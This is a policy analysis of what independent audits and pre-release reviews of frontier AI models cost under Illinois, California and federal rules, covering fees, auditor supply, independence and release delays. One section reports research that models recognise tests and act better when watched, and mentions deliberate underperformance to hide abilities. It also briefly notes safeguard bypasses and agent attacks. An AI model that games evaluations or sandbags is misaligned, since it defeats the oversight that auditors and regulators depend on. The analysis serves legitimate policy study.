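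Higher AALs cost more mostly because they take more labour and time. AAL-1 needs one evaluation organisation or a small team. AAL-2 may need subcontractors for biology or security, with a lead auditor who takes responsibility for their work. AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors over years, and AAL-4 probably requires government involvement too. Brundage and colleagues think that automation could lower some of these costs, but that auditors may have to spend the savings on more computing as models become more dangerous.

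The prices are weak evidence. Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to them and give AAL-3 and AAL-4 the same figure, which is hard to believe because AAL-4 involves duplicate teams and destructive hardware tests. As of January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. The evidence for AAL-1 is stronger, since they count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits of that kind.

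The Illinois audit doesn't match any of the four levels. The levels combine checks on a company's promises with new tests of its models, and they include harms the state laws don't cover, such as emotional dependence on AI. But an AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements and can miss gaps between its documents and its practice, which an Illinois auditor is supposed to describe. AAL-2 is closer, because the auditor can confirm that a company followed its own release procedure. An Illinois auditor could do that part of the work and skip most of the model tests, which suggests a price between a few hundred thousand dollars and a little over $1 million a year.

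At those prices, the fine for skipping a first audit is a weak deterrent, because it is at most $1 million, about the starting price of an AAL-2 audit. The attorney general might also treat the missing public summary as a separate violation, but the act is unclear on this.

### Staff time and preparation

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes the costs of audits that a company commissions voluntarily to find out whether it follows its own safety framework. Besides paying the auditor's fee, the company needs senior managers to negotiate the terms, employees to give interviews, and lawyers to check what information it shares. If the relevant records are scattered across several departments, the work takes longer and the fee rises. Some of these costs stay the same even when the audit is narrow, so they fall more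 heavily on smaller companies.

Before the audit can start, someone also has to turn the framework into things an auditor can check. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, which a company wants to keep accurate after release. They translate this into five checks:

- two named people monitor the safety case;
- the engineer on call has a procedure for escalating incidents;
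- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback;
- staff review the possible threats every quarter;
- staff meet to discuss the safety case after each release.

If the company's framework has been turned into a list of checks, the auditor tests a random selection of them. Writing the list costs money, and it may need rewriting when the framework changes. Without a list, the auditor has to work from the framework as written, which is cheaper at the start but leaves more room for argument. A vague promise may take hours to interpret, and the auditor may still conclude that there isn't enough information to judge compliance.

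Homewood and colleagues set out three packages: minimalist, intermediate and comprehensive. The table compares the minimalist and comprehensive packages with the Illinois requirements.

| Choice | Minimalist | Comprehensive | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm with technical specialists | Any competent, independent firm with experience of using frontier safety specialists |
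| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes, public documents | Also internal procedures, interviews, logs and technical evidence | All materials reasonably necessary |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | Detailed list of checks | Generally accepted standards and best practices |
| Publication | Announce that the audit took place | Publish a summary; share details privately | Publish a summary and a redacted report |
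| Response to failures | No delay | Delay some actions until key failures are fixed | No delay required |
| Timing | When it suits the company | Every 12 months | Every year |

The minimalist package would not satisfy Illinois law. An accounting firm with no experience of using frontier safety specialists would not qualify, and board minutes alone would hardly support a detailed assessment of internal controls. The company would also have to publish far more. But the law allows a wide choice of evidence and method, which is where the packages differ most in labour. Homewood and colleagues think that either the minimalist or the middle package is feasible for a leading developer's first review.

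Suggested ways to save money include appointing one employee to deal with the auditor, involving lawyers early and carrying out an internal review first. An internal review shifts work from the auditor to the company's own staff, so it reduces the total cost only if the staff can find and fix problems more cheaply. That is likely when the auditor would otherwise have to search for a missing document.

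Latham & Watkins expects developers that comply with the California and New York laws to meet most of the Illinois act with modest adjustments. It adds that they can adapt existing rules for outside testers to auditors. This overlap may lower the price of an audit, but the scarcity of firms that know both auditing and frontier AI may raise it.

### The cost of letting someone in

An auditor who can read Northlake's security procedures can also leak them or lose them to a thief. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, or about 12 a year. That figure covers outside suppliers of many kinds, so it doesn't show that auditors are especially dangerous, but a frontier developer has more to lose than most companies. If an audit created a one-in-10,000 chance of losing a model worth $1 billion, the expected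 loss would be $100,000, which might be a substantial addition to the fee.

Companies can reduce the risk of leaks by vetting auditors, recording which files they open, limiting each person's access and keeping sensitive papers in a supervised room. Northlake pays for these measures whether or not anything goes wrong. It may recover some of the cost if an auditor finds security weaknesses that its own staff missed. Homewood and colleagues think this benefit may outweigh the added risk, but they measure neither. The balance depends on how much auditors can see, because one who sees only organisation charts has little to leak and is unlikely to find a security weakness.

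### An estimate for Northlake

The main costs for Northlake in a year are

*audit cost = auditor hours × hourly fee + outside specialists + staff hours × hourly staff cost*

Suppose Northlake's framework contains 40 promises, with five checks for each. A thin audit takes one hour per check, and a thorough one takes six. Planning, assessing internal controls and writing the report add 300 hours to either audit. The auditor charges $400 an hour, and Northlake's staff cost $250 an hour, which corresponds to the $40,000 a month in its testing budget. For the thorough audit, Northlake also pays specialists $250,000 to repeat some of its tests. All these figures are invented for illustration.

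| Cost | Thin audit | Thorough audit |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 500 hours: $200,000 | 1,500 hours: $600,000 |
| Outside specialists | – | $250,000 |
| Northlake's staff | 400 hours: $100,000 | 2,000 hours: $500,000 |
| Total | $300,000 | $1,350,000 |

Under the same statute and framework, one audit can cost 4.5 times as much as another. In the thorough audit, Northlake's own staff account for 37% of the cost. If Northlake doubled the number of promises in its framework, the auditor would need another 1,200 hours for a thorough audit and charge another $480,000. Writing the list of checks in the first year might take six months of staff time and cost $240,000.

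For comparison, Northlake spends $9.72 million on testing in a year with four releases. The audit would add between 3% and 14% to that.

### Audits of very large online platforms

The nearest working example of a yearly compliance audit for technology companies comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates how online services handle illegal content and other risks. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The second round of audits, in 2024/2025, covered 23 services, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

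The largest platforms pay their auditors separately from the supervisory fees they owe the European Commission. The Commission charged them €58.2 million in 2024 to fund its own supervision in 2025 (Euronews, 2025). That averages about €2.5 million for each of 23 services, but the average is misleading because each fee is capped at 0.05% of the provider's worldwide profit, so a provider with no profit owes nothing.

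The right comparison in Illinois is the yearly charge that large developers pay towards the state agency's costs. This charge is also separate from the audit. Illinois divides the agency's costs pro rata and has no cap tied to profit, so an AI developer that loses money still has to contribute.

The audits differ in breadth. According to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*, DSA auditors must check a platform's compliance with all its obligations under that law and give a clear opinion. Those obligations range from handling complaints to labelling advertisements. An Illinois auditor checks one section of one act, which should take fewer hours.

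The required depth of the audit also differs. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* notes that DSA auditors must provide "reasonable" assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence. Auditors in other fields also offer "limited" assurance, which takes less work. The Illinois act doesn't specify which level it requires. If the attorney general or the courts came to expect reasonable assurance, the thin audit in Northlake's estimate would no longer be enough, and the price would rise without any change to the act.

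Detailed rules can make an audit cheaper to plan even if they make it take longer to carry out. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how DSA auditors should work. Illinois auditors will have to devise much of their own method, and their first customers will probably pay for that. A DSA audit of a large platform is therefore likely to need more hours than an Illinois audit of the same company, but it is not a reliable guide to what each hour of the Illinois audit will cost.

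### Financial audits of large technology companies

Financial audits are an appealing second comparison because companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose what they pay for them. The work also overlaps with the Illinois audit, since financial auditors have access to confidential records and check a company's specific statements and the internal controls behind them.

Financial audit fees are a poor guide to the cost of a frontier audit, because a financial auditor's workload grows with the number of subsidiaries, countries and transactions, while a frontier auditor's grows with the number of models and promises. Google's accounts include advertising sales all over the world, but the Illinois audit would examine only its compliance with the section on frontier models. Multiplying Northlake's revenue by Google's ratio of financial audit fees to revenue would therefore give a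 figure unrelated to the work of auditing Northlake.

For a company like Google, a financial audit probably costs comfortably more than an Illinois audit would. A young laboratory might pay more for the Illinois audit. Its accounts could be simple, with one product and a few large customers, while its safety framework is long and few outsiders understand its models. Its financial auditors could also use standard accounting rules and their files from previous years, but those doing the Illinois audit would have neither.

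A high fee does not guarantee that an auditor will find problems. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed or tolerated enormous frauds. They also describe a lasting gap between what the public thinks a financial audit promises and what auditors undertake to do. The public could misunderstand compliance audits in Illinois in the same way.

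## Whether there are enough qualified and independent auditors

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire auditors, but the profession of frontier AI auditing barely exists. It has no qualifying exam, no settled methods and no professional body that can expel bad members. Legislators can set the date when demand begins, but training people to understand both audit evidence and frontier models takes years.

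### How a shortage would show

Suppose twelve developers each want the thorough audit in Northlake's estimate, which takes 1,500 auditor hours. They need 18,000 hours in total, but qualified auditors can offer only 12,000. Fees rise because developers cannot legally delay their audits until fees fall. Higher fees attract new auditors, but slowly, and some of them would otherwise have been testing models.

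A shortage of auditors can instead lower the quality of audits, because Illinois sets no minimum number of hours. Twelve audits of 1,000 hours each would use all 12,000 available auditor hours, while twelve audits of 500 hours each would use only half. Every developer would then have its report and the shortage would appear to be over, but the auditors would have read signed statements instead of checking logs. The small fine for skipping an audit also gives developers little reason to bid high for scarce auditors.

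### Counting the auditors and the work

Nobody has published a list of the companies that will count as large frontier developers in 2028. New York and Illinois should get a first count from the disclosure statements they begin collecting in January 2027. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI will almost certainly qualify. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia easily pass the revenue threshold and will qualify if they train a frontier model. Chinese groups such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent might also qualify, though an American state would find it harder to enforce the law against them. A reasonable guess is 8 to 15 companies.

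The supply side is just as informal. The table lists 13 of the best-known candidates, and it is not a complete census.

| Kind of organisation | Examples | What it could contribute | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist evaluators | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, FAR.AI, Transluce, Gray Swan | Knowledge of models, biology or hacking | Small staffs; past work for the companies they would audit |
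| Large accounting firms | Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC | Thousands of people trained to check records and controls | Few specialists in frontier models |
| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Technical staff and experience of testing unreleased models | Developers can't hire them as their auditors |

METR, a specialist evaluator, spent enough on salaries in 2024 to pay roughly 17 to 28 people at the rates in its tax filing.

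Compliance audits of twelve developers would take only about 17 full-time people, including five specialists. This assumes that an auditor bills 1,500 hours a year, which is enough for one thorough audit. It also assumes that each developer spends $250,000 on outside specialists, as Northlake does, which buys another 625 hours at $400 an hour. If all twelve wanted their audits done in the same three months, they would need about 68 people. An accounting firm could supply most of the general auditors, and the Illinois act lets it qualify by contracting with specialists rather than employing them.

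Adequacy assessments would need far more people. Stein and colleagues estimate that some model or security audits need up to a dozen people to gather evidence about a single threat. If six very large developers each needed a dozen people working all year on each of the three kinds of catastrophic risk in the FRONTIER Act, the total would be 216. That is an upper-end figure, since a team could move between companies. It is still consistent with Stein and colleagues' estimate, based on nine other audit regimes, that a public body closely involved in auditing advanced AI would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States. They call that estimate a rough approximation and scaled it to the industry's 2024 revenue of $25 billion.

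There are probably enough people for the Illinois audit, as long as the accounting firms take part and the specialists spread themselves across several audits, but there are not enough for continuous adequacy assessments of every leading developer.

Independence rules further reduce the number of eligible auditors. METR has piloted risk assessments with five developers, so it knows their work unusually well, but a rule against auditors reviewing their own earlier work could keep it from auditing some of what it assessed. Developers are also among the main employers of people with the right skills, and a recent employee can't credibly audit a former team.

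### California's registry and its designated auditors

California has begun to regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a compulsory registry of auditors, and SB 813, which creates a voluntary state credential recognising their expertise.

Registration under AB 1405 mostly requires disclosure. An auditor gives the state's Government Operations Agency its contact details, certifications, services and operating procedure, and lists the California laws it audits against, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq. The auditor also pays an annual fee, puts its registration number on its advertisements and keeps its audit reports for at least ten years. From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes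 or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

Under the independence rules, registered auditors can't take on an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also can't evaluate their own previous work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the past 12 months. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants in good standing are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, and their existing board investigates complaints against them.

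The legislature loosened one of these rules as it amended the bill. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the bill's official digests, shows that an early version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final digest bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor can therefore sign Northlake's report on a Friday and apply for a job there on Monday, unless the general rule on conflicts forbids it. A longer ban might have discouraged people from becoming auditors in a field with so few specialists, but the final rule leaves auditors a reason to please a company they may want to work for.

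Registration also doesn't prove that an auditor is competent. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a legislative committee that an earlier draft was premature because AI auditing lacked objective standards. She warned that a registry without such standards would encourage poor audits and create distrust. Her point holds until standards exist, since customers may mistake a registration number for a mark of quality. But a registry does give the state a list of auditors and a way to remove dishonest ones.

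SB 813 is meant to deal with competence. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has the agency designate auditors as IVOs if they have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing assessment methods. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests and metrics they propose to use. The agency must consider their staff, how they manage conflicts and their independence from the companies they assess. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at "reasonable market rates", but not on terms that depend on the result. It must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and changes in its funding. The agency can suspend or end a designation for reasons including misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

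An earlier version would have set up a state commission and counted an assessment against an "advanced safety standard" as a covered audit, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final definition covers only controls needed to comply with state law. California will therefore certify that an organisation knows how to judge danger without giving it a legal standard of adequacy to apply.

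SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an independent verification organization or undergo an audit. The main incentive to do so is that if someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That might be worth paying for, although nobody yet knows how much weight a judge would give the audit.

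Newsom shortened the timetable on 18 September 2026 with Executive Order N-9-26, after a series of security incidents that included an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the date for the registry. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) supports the December date.

| Date | Event |
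|---|---|
| 1 May 2027 | California publishes its requirements and criteria for IVOs (the statute allowed until 1 January 2028) |
| 1 December 2027 | California's auditor registry is due (the statute allowed until 1 January 2029) |
| 1 January 2028 | The Illinois audit duty begins |
| 1 January 2029 | California's ban on unregistered auditors begins |

If the agency keeps to these dates, developers will be able to look for an Illinois auditor among California's first registrants and perhaps its first IVOs, though Illinois doesn't require either credential. An Illinois audit may not count as a covered audit in California, because "state law" in the California acts most naturally means California law. Since a developer's framework normally serves both states, an auditor working in California would be prudent to register.

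The order also called for a group of experts to advise on whether California should require outside verification, and Newsom released their recommendations on 18 November 2026. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations would require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The state would license IVOs and could revoke their licences. If the legislature enacted these proposals, demand for auditors would rise far beyond what the Illinois audit creates. Virginia is moving more slowly. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that the state has asked a legislative commission to study licensing IVOs, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

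### A federal licence

A California designation would be optional for auditors, but the FRONTIER Act would require anyone who performs its adequacy assessments to hold a licence. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives the Department of Commerce 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan covering its tests, staff qualifications, any subcontractors and how it will keep its methods up to date. Commerce would have to find that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

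| | California designation | Federal licence in the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Nobody | Any body that performs the required adequacy assessments |
| Who must hire a holder | Nobody | Very large frontier developers |
| Who chooses and pays | The developer | The developer |
| Standard to apply | None set | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk |
| Grounds for losing it | Procedures still to come | Include obsolete methods, lost independence and failure to spot inadequate safeguards |
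| Liability | No special protection | Immune from claims over catastrophic harm, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury |

The immunity clause partly addresses the scarcity of auditors. An evaluator with $10 million in revenue could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might not find an insurer willing to cover one, so without immunity it might never apply for a licence. But the clause also removes the threat of a lawsuit for careless work, and the main deterrent left would be the threat of losing the licence. If only two or three IVOs existed, Commerce might hesitate to revoke a licence, because closing one IVO could leave several developers unable to meet their own legal duty.

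The bill's assessment duty could also take effect before there are enough IVOs. It starts for every very large developer once one licensed IVO has capacity for "an engagement", which could mean room for a single client. If six developers had to hire an IVO within the year and the only one available could serve one of them, it could charge almost anything, and the other five developers could face fines of up to $1 million a day. Congress could avoid this by tying each developer's deadline to whether an IVO is available to that developer, though it would then have to stop developers from turning down every IVO on offer. The bill does require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on the number, capacity and independence of licensed IVOs.

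### When the audited company chooses and pays

Illinois, California and the FRONTIER Act's audit clause all forbid fees that depend on an audit's result. Northlake therefore can't offer a bonus for a clean report, but it can still hire a different auditor next year. An auditor who charges $600,000 a year and hopes to keep the client for five more years has $3 million in future fees at stake when she decides how to describe a serious failure. Drawing on the auditing literature, Stein and colleagues classify auditors chosen by the audited company as likely to be lenient because they want to be chosen again. Auditors appointed by a public body also want to be reappointed, but they have to satisfy that body rather than the company.

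A shortage could make auditors more independent, because an auditor with a waiting list can afford to lose a client. But auditors depend on AI laboratories for more than money. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, so this pressure comes from its need for access to their models and staff, and a rule about fees would not reduce it.

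### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) has the best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. It reports a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, in western India. The state already required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and sent reports to the regulator. Each plant picked its own auditor and negotiated the fee.

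The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 control plants carried on as before. For the 233 treatment plants, the researchers changed several things at once:

- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- they paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit;
- they sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings;
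- in the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

They also had engineers take readings at control plants to check the ordinary audit reports. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, but the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Auditors at plants in the treatment group were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Auditors who worked for both groups in the same period also reported more honestly at the treatment-group plants, which no longer chose their own auditors, so a lack of skill can't explain the false reports. The treatment-group plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

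The experiment is strong evidence that the whole package worked, but weaker evidence about each part, because the treatment plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together. A government that copied only the central payment could not assume it would get the same 80% improvement.

The repeat measurements would be the easiest part to carry over to compliance audits. Northlake's auditor makes 200 checks, each of which takes six hours in a thorough audit. A second auditor could repeat 20 of them, chosen at random, for $48,000, or 8% of the first auditor's fee. The two auditors should agree on whether Northlake ran its virus test before the release, or kept its filter on for a particular customer, because these questions have definite answers. The FRONTIER Act would allow a similar check on findings about adequacy, by letting Commerce order an extra assessment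 to reproduce an IVO's findings. But two honest assessors may disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough, because no instrument can measure that.

Random assignment is harder to transfer to frontier AI, because Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to serve them. If only three bodies can assess a frontier developer and one of them helped to write its framework, only two are left to choose from. Paying for accuracy also works less well with small numbers, because a regulator needs many repeated checks to tell a careless auditor from an unlucky one. With a dozen developers, an official could assign auditors and rotate them, and the California experts recommended that the state consider making such assignments. Auditors would then have less reason to write a lenient report to win next year's contract, but they would also need a legal right of access to escape the pressure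 that Saurous described.

The fall in pollution may not have an equivalent in AI either. Gujarat's regulator could punish a plant for emissions that an honest report revealed. In Illinois, an honest report that Northlake's filter is weak leads to no penalty if Northlake never promised a strong one in its framework.

### What a cheap audit can establish

Even a competent and honest auditor may have trouble learning how a model behaves, because some models can recognise a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could tell test conversations from ordinary use far better than chance. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that models misbehaved less when they reasoned that they were being tested. The *International AI Safety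 Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues) concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

A pass is weaker evidence of safety if a harmful model can recognise the test and behave well throughout. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a model has a harmful tendency, and that a test catches the tendency 90% of the time when the model behaves naturally. A pass then lowers the chance to about 2%. If a harmful model has a 60% chance of recognising the test and behaving well, the test catches it only 36% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 14%. The audit costs the same in both cases. Nobody can yet measure the recognition rate reliably for a new model.

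Test recognition matters most for tests of what a model tends to do. To hide a dangerous ability, a model would have to recognise the test and also deliberately perform badly. A filter that runs as a separate program doesn't change its behaviour because the main model has noticed a test. An auditor can also confirm from secure records that Northlake ran its virus test on 3 March and released the model on 20 March, whether or not the model recognised the test. A limited compliance audit can therefore still establish whether the company kept its more concrete promises.

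A short outside test can't establish that the model is safe, and a clean result could mislead people who think it does. To learn more, an assessor can build tasks that closely resemble real use, compare test results with customer logs, or examine the model's internal workings for signs that it recognizes it is being tested. All of these need deeper access, more time and scarcer specialists, which adds to the shortage of auditors. Engadget's *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". That would let them watch how a model behaves in everyday work inside the company. It would also need people on site at each developer for most of the year, whereas the thin audit in Northlake's estimate takes 500 hours.

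## What waiting for tests costs

A safety test that costs Northlake $1 million can cost it many times more if the company can't sell the finished model until the results arrive. But a test delays the release only if it takes longer than the company's other launch preparations. Suppose Northlake finishes training its model on day 0 and needs 25 days to prepare its servers, set prices and write instructions for customers. A ten-day virus test that starts on day 0 would end while this work was still under way, so it wouldn't delay the release.

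Testers can't start on the filter until engineers finish it. If engineers finish on day 18 and testers need 12 days to attack the filter, the launch moves from day 25 to day 30. Northlake has then tested for 22 days and delayed its launch by five. If the filter fails, engineers repair it and testers start again, which delays the launch further. An eight-week laboratory trial on the finished model would delay the launch until day 56.

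### Publishing, waiting and blocking

California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish their results at release but set no waiting period. Northlake's lawyers can draft the report while engineers prepare the servers, so the requirement delays a launch only if the report is finished last.

A fixed review window gives the government or an outside evaluator a set time with the model before release. How long it delays the release depends mostly on when the window opens. A 30-day window that opens on day 0 delays Northlake by five days, because Northlake needed 25 days to get the product ready anyway. If the window opens only when the product is ready to launch, the delay is the full 30 days.

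A power to block models doesn't routinely delay releases, but it can be used at any time to stop a launch or withdraw a product. If Northlake puts the chance of a 90-day order at 2% per release, 90 days being the length of a final order under the FRONTIER Act, the expected delay is only 1.8 days. That average is little help in planning, because the actual delay will be either zero or 90 days.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

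President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told federal agencies to design a voluntary review window only for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark. Participating developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners", which the government helps to select.

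The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, not before the public one. The order sets no limit on how long the trusted partners may have the model before the public does. Law firms have described the window more loosely. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* opens by calling it a review before public release. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, tell developers to plan for up to 30 days before releasing a model "more broadly". Both mention the trusted partners later, but a reader who stopped before then might expect a public release after 30 days.

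The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. An early draft would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By May the draft made the review voluntary but set a 90-day window. Fortune (2026) describes this as up to 90 days and SiliconANGLE (2026) as at least 90, and only the first would let reviewers finish early. Trump postponed the signing on 21 May, and the final order cut the window to 30 days.

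The 30-day limit did little to restrain the government in two cases that summer. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days later, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

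OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 publicly on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners instead. Government scientists ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had then given a "green light" for a public launch on 9 July. A White House official denied this, saying no such permission was "required or granted". The 13-day wait fell between the limited and public releases, the stage the order leaves open-ended.

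*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. No law required OpenAI to wait, as the White House says, but OpenAI had good reason to agree to the request because it had just watched a rival lose its best product for refusing one.

Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the agencies finished the framework in August, but the White House had still not published it by 13 October. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points out that the GPT-5.6 case left it unclear when the waiting period starts, what justifies extending it and what happens when it ends. She proposes a maximum period, after which the company could release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons.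 The Atlantic Council recommends that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless officials renew them with new evidence. Either rule would let companies plan for the delay.

The wait also depends on how many models the government can test. Its main civilian testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had completed more than 40 assessments by spring 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But the centre, which the administration has since renamed, gets only $10 million a year and has no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If it tested one model at a time, spent 20 days on each and received three in the same week, the third developer would get its results on day 60, and a firm 30-day limit would allow that model to be released untested.

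### Putting a price on the delay

The net cost of a delay is

*cost of delay = profit lost during the delay − profit merely postponed − expected harm avoided*

While a company waits for tests, it loses only the profit the new model would have added, because it keeps selling its older ones. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic switched off Fable 5, customers could still use Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

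Some of that profit is only postponed. If a customer signs the same one-year contract a month later, the company loses little more than a month's interest. But it loses the profit permanently if the customer buys from a rival in the meantime, or if the next model still arrives on its original date, so that this one sells for five months instead of six.

The expected harm that waiting avoids is the fall in the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage the accident would do. Waiting avoids some harm if testers find a fault and the company fixes it, or if defenders use the time to repair their own systems, but keeping a safe model in a queue for 30 days avoids none.

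Take a developer much larger than Northlake, with revenue running at $47 billion a year. Assume that:

- the new model raises that rate by 5%;
- half of the extra revenue is profit;
- 40% of that profit is merely postponed.

The new model is then worth $2.35 billion a year in revenue, or about $193 million over 30 days. Half of that, $97 million, is profit. Since 40% of the profit is postponed rather than lost, the wait costs $58 million. The last column of the table shows how much the wait would have to reduce the chance of a $10 billion disaster to cover its cost.

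| Delay | Extra revenue | Profit | Profit lost for good | Break-even fall in the chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | $32 million | $16 million | $10 million | 0.10 percentage points |
| 13 days (as for GPT-5.6) | $84 million | $42 million | $25 million | 0.25 points |
| 30 days | $193 million | $97 million | $58 million | 0.58 points |
| 90 days | $579 million | $290 million | $174 million | 1.74 points |

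For a 30-day wait, the break-even point is about one chance in 170. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, it falls to one in 1,700. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well, so analysts who agreed on every commercial figure could still disagree about whether the wait is worth it.

The company bears the whole $58 million loss from waiting, but most of the damage from a disaster would fall on other people, so a company deciding alone has too little reason to wait. As a measure of the public's loss, the formula omits what customers lose by not having the model, and it includes sales that go to rivals, even though the economy as a whole may lose very little from them.

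The Fable 5 shutdown shows how much depends on the last term. Officials acted after reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and made it perform forbidden cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. If they were right, the 19-day shutdown prevented almost no harm. Outsiders can't check whether they were, because the government disclosed no specific threat.

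Under the same assumptions, a 30-day delay would permanently lose Northlake, which has $4 billion in revenue, $4.9 million in profit. That is about twice the $2.43 million it spends on testing each model in a year with four releases. The larger developer might spend only a little more than Northlake on testing, but the same delay would cost it $58 million. A five-day delay would cost Northlake $0.8 million, so when the waiting period starts can matter more than the price of the tests.

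### Losing ground to rivals

Trump said he had postponed the order because it could get in the way of America's lead over China. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, similarly warned after the GPT-5.6 preview that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models abroad. AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, is also worried about domestic competition, because a licensing regime can become a barrier that protects established companies from newcomers.

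The argument is that customers who can't get the delayed model will buy a rival's and may stay with it. All of the delayed profit would then be lost, instead of some being postponed, so a 30-day delay would cost the larger developer $97 million instead of $58 million. Losing customers worth 1% of its revenue for a year would also reduce its sales by $470 million. The developer would have less to spend on its next model, and the rival would have more.

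The usual reply is that a common rule delays every covered company equally. Suppose one developer is ready to launch on 1 March and another on 20 March. If both wait 30 days, they launch on 31 March and 19 April, and the first keeps its 19-day lead. If only the first waits, it launches 11 days after the second.

This reply works for a compulsory rule with clear coverage, but the June order lets developers decline to take part, and its threshold is classified. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of a preview of the framework, so the large companies that saw it can plan for a review better than their competitors. Anthropic's 19 days and OpenAI's 13 came from separate negotiations, which might favor well-connected companies over unpopular ones.

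The reply is weakest for Chinese developers, because they have little reason to give the NSA their unreleased models. Congress could require a review of every model sold in the United States, but Chinese companies could still sell theirs elsewhere without waiting for one.

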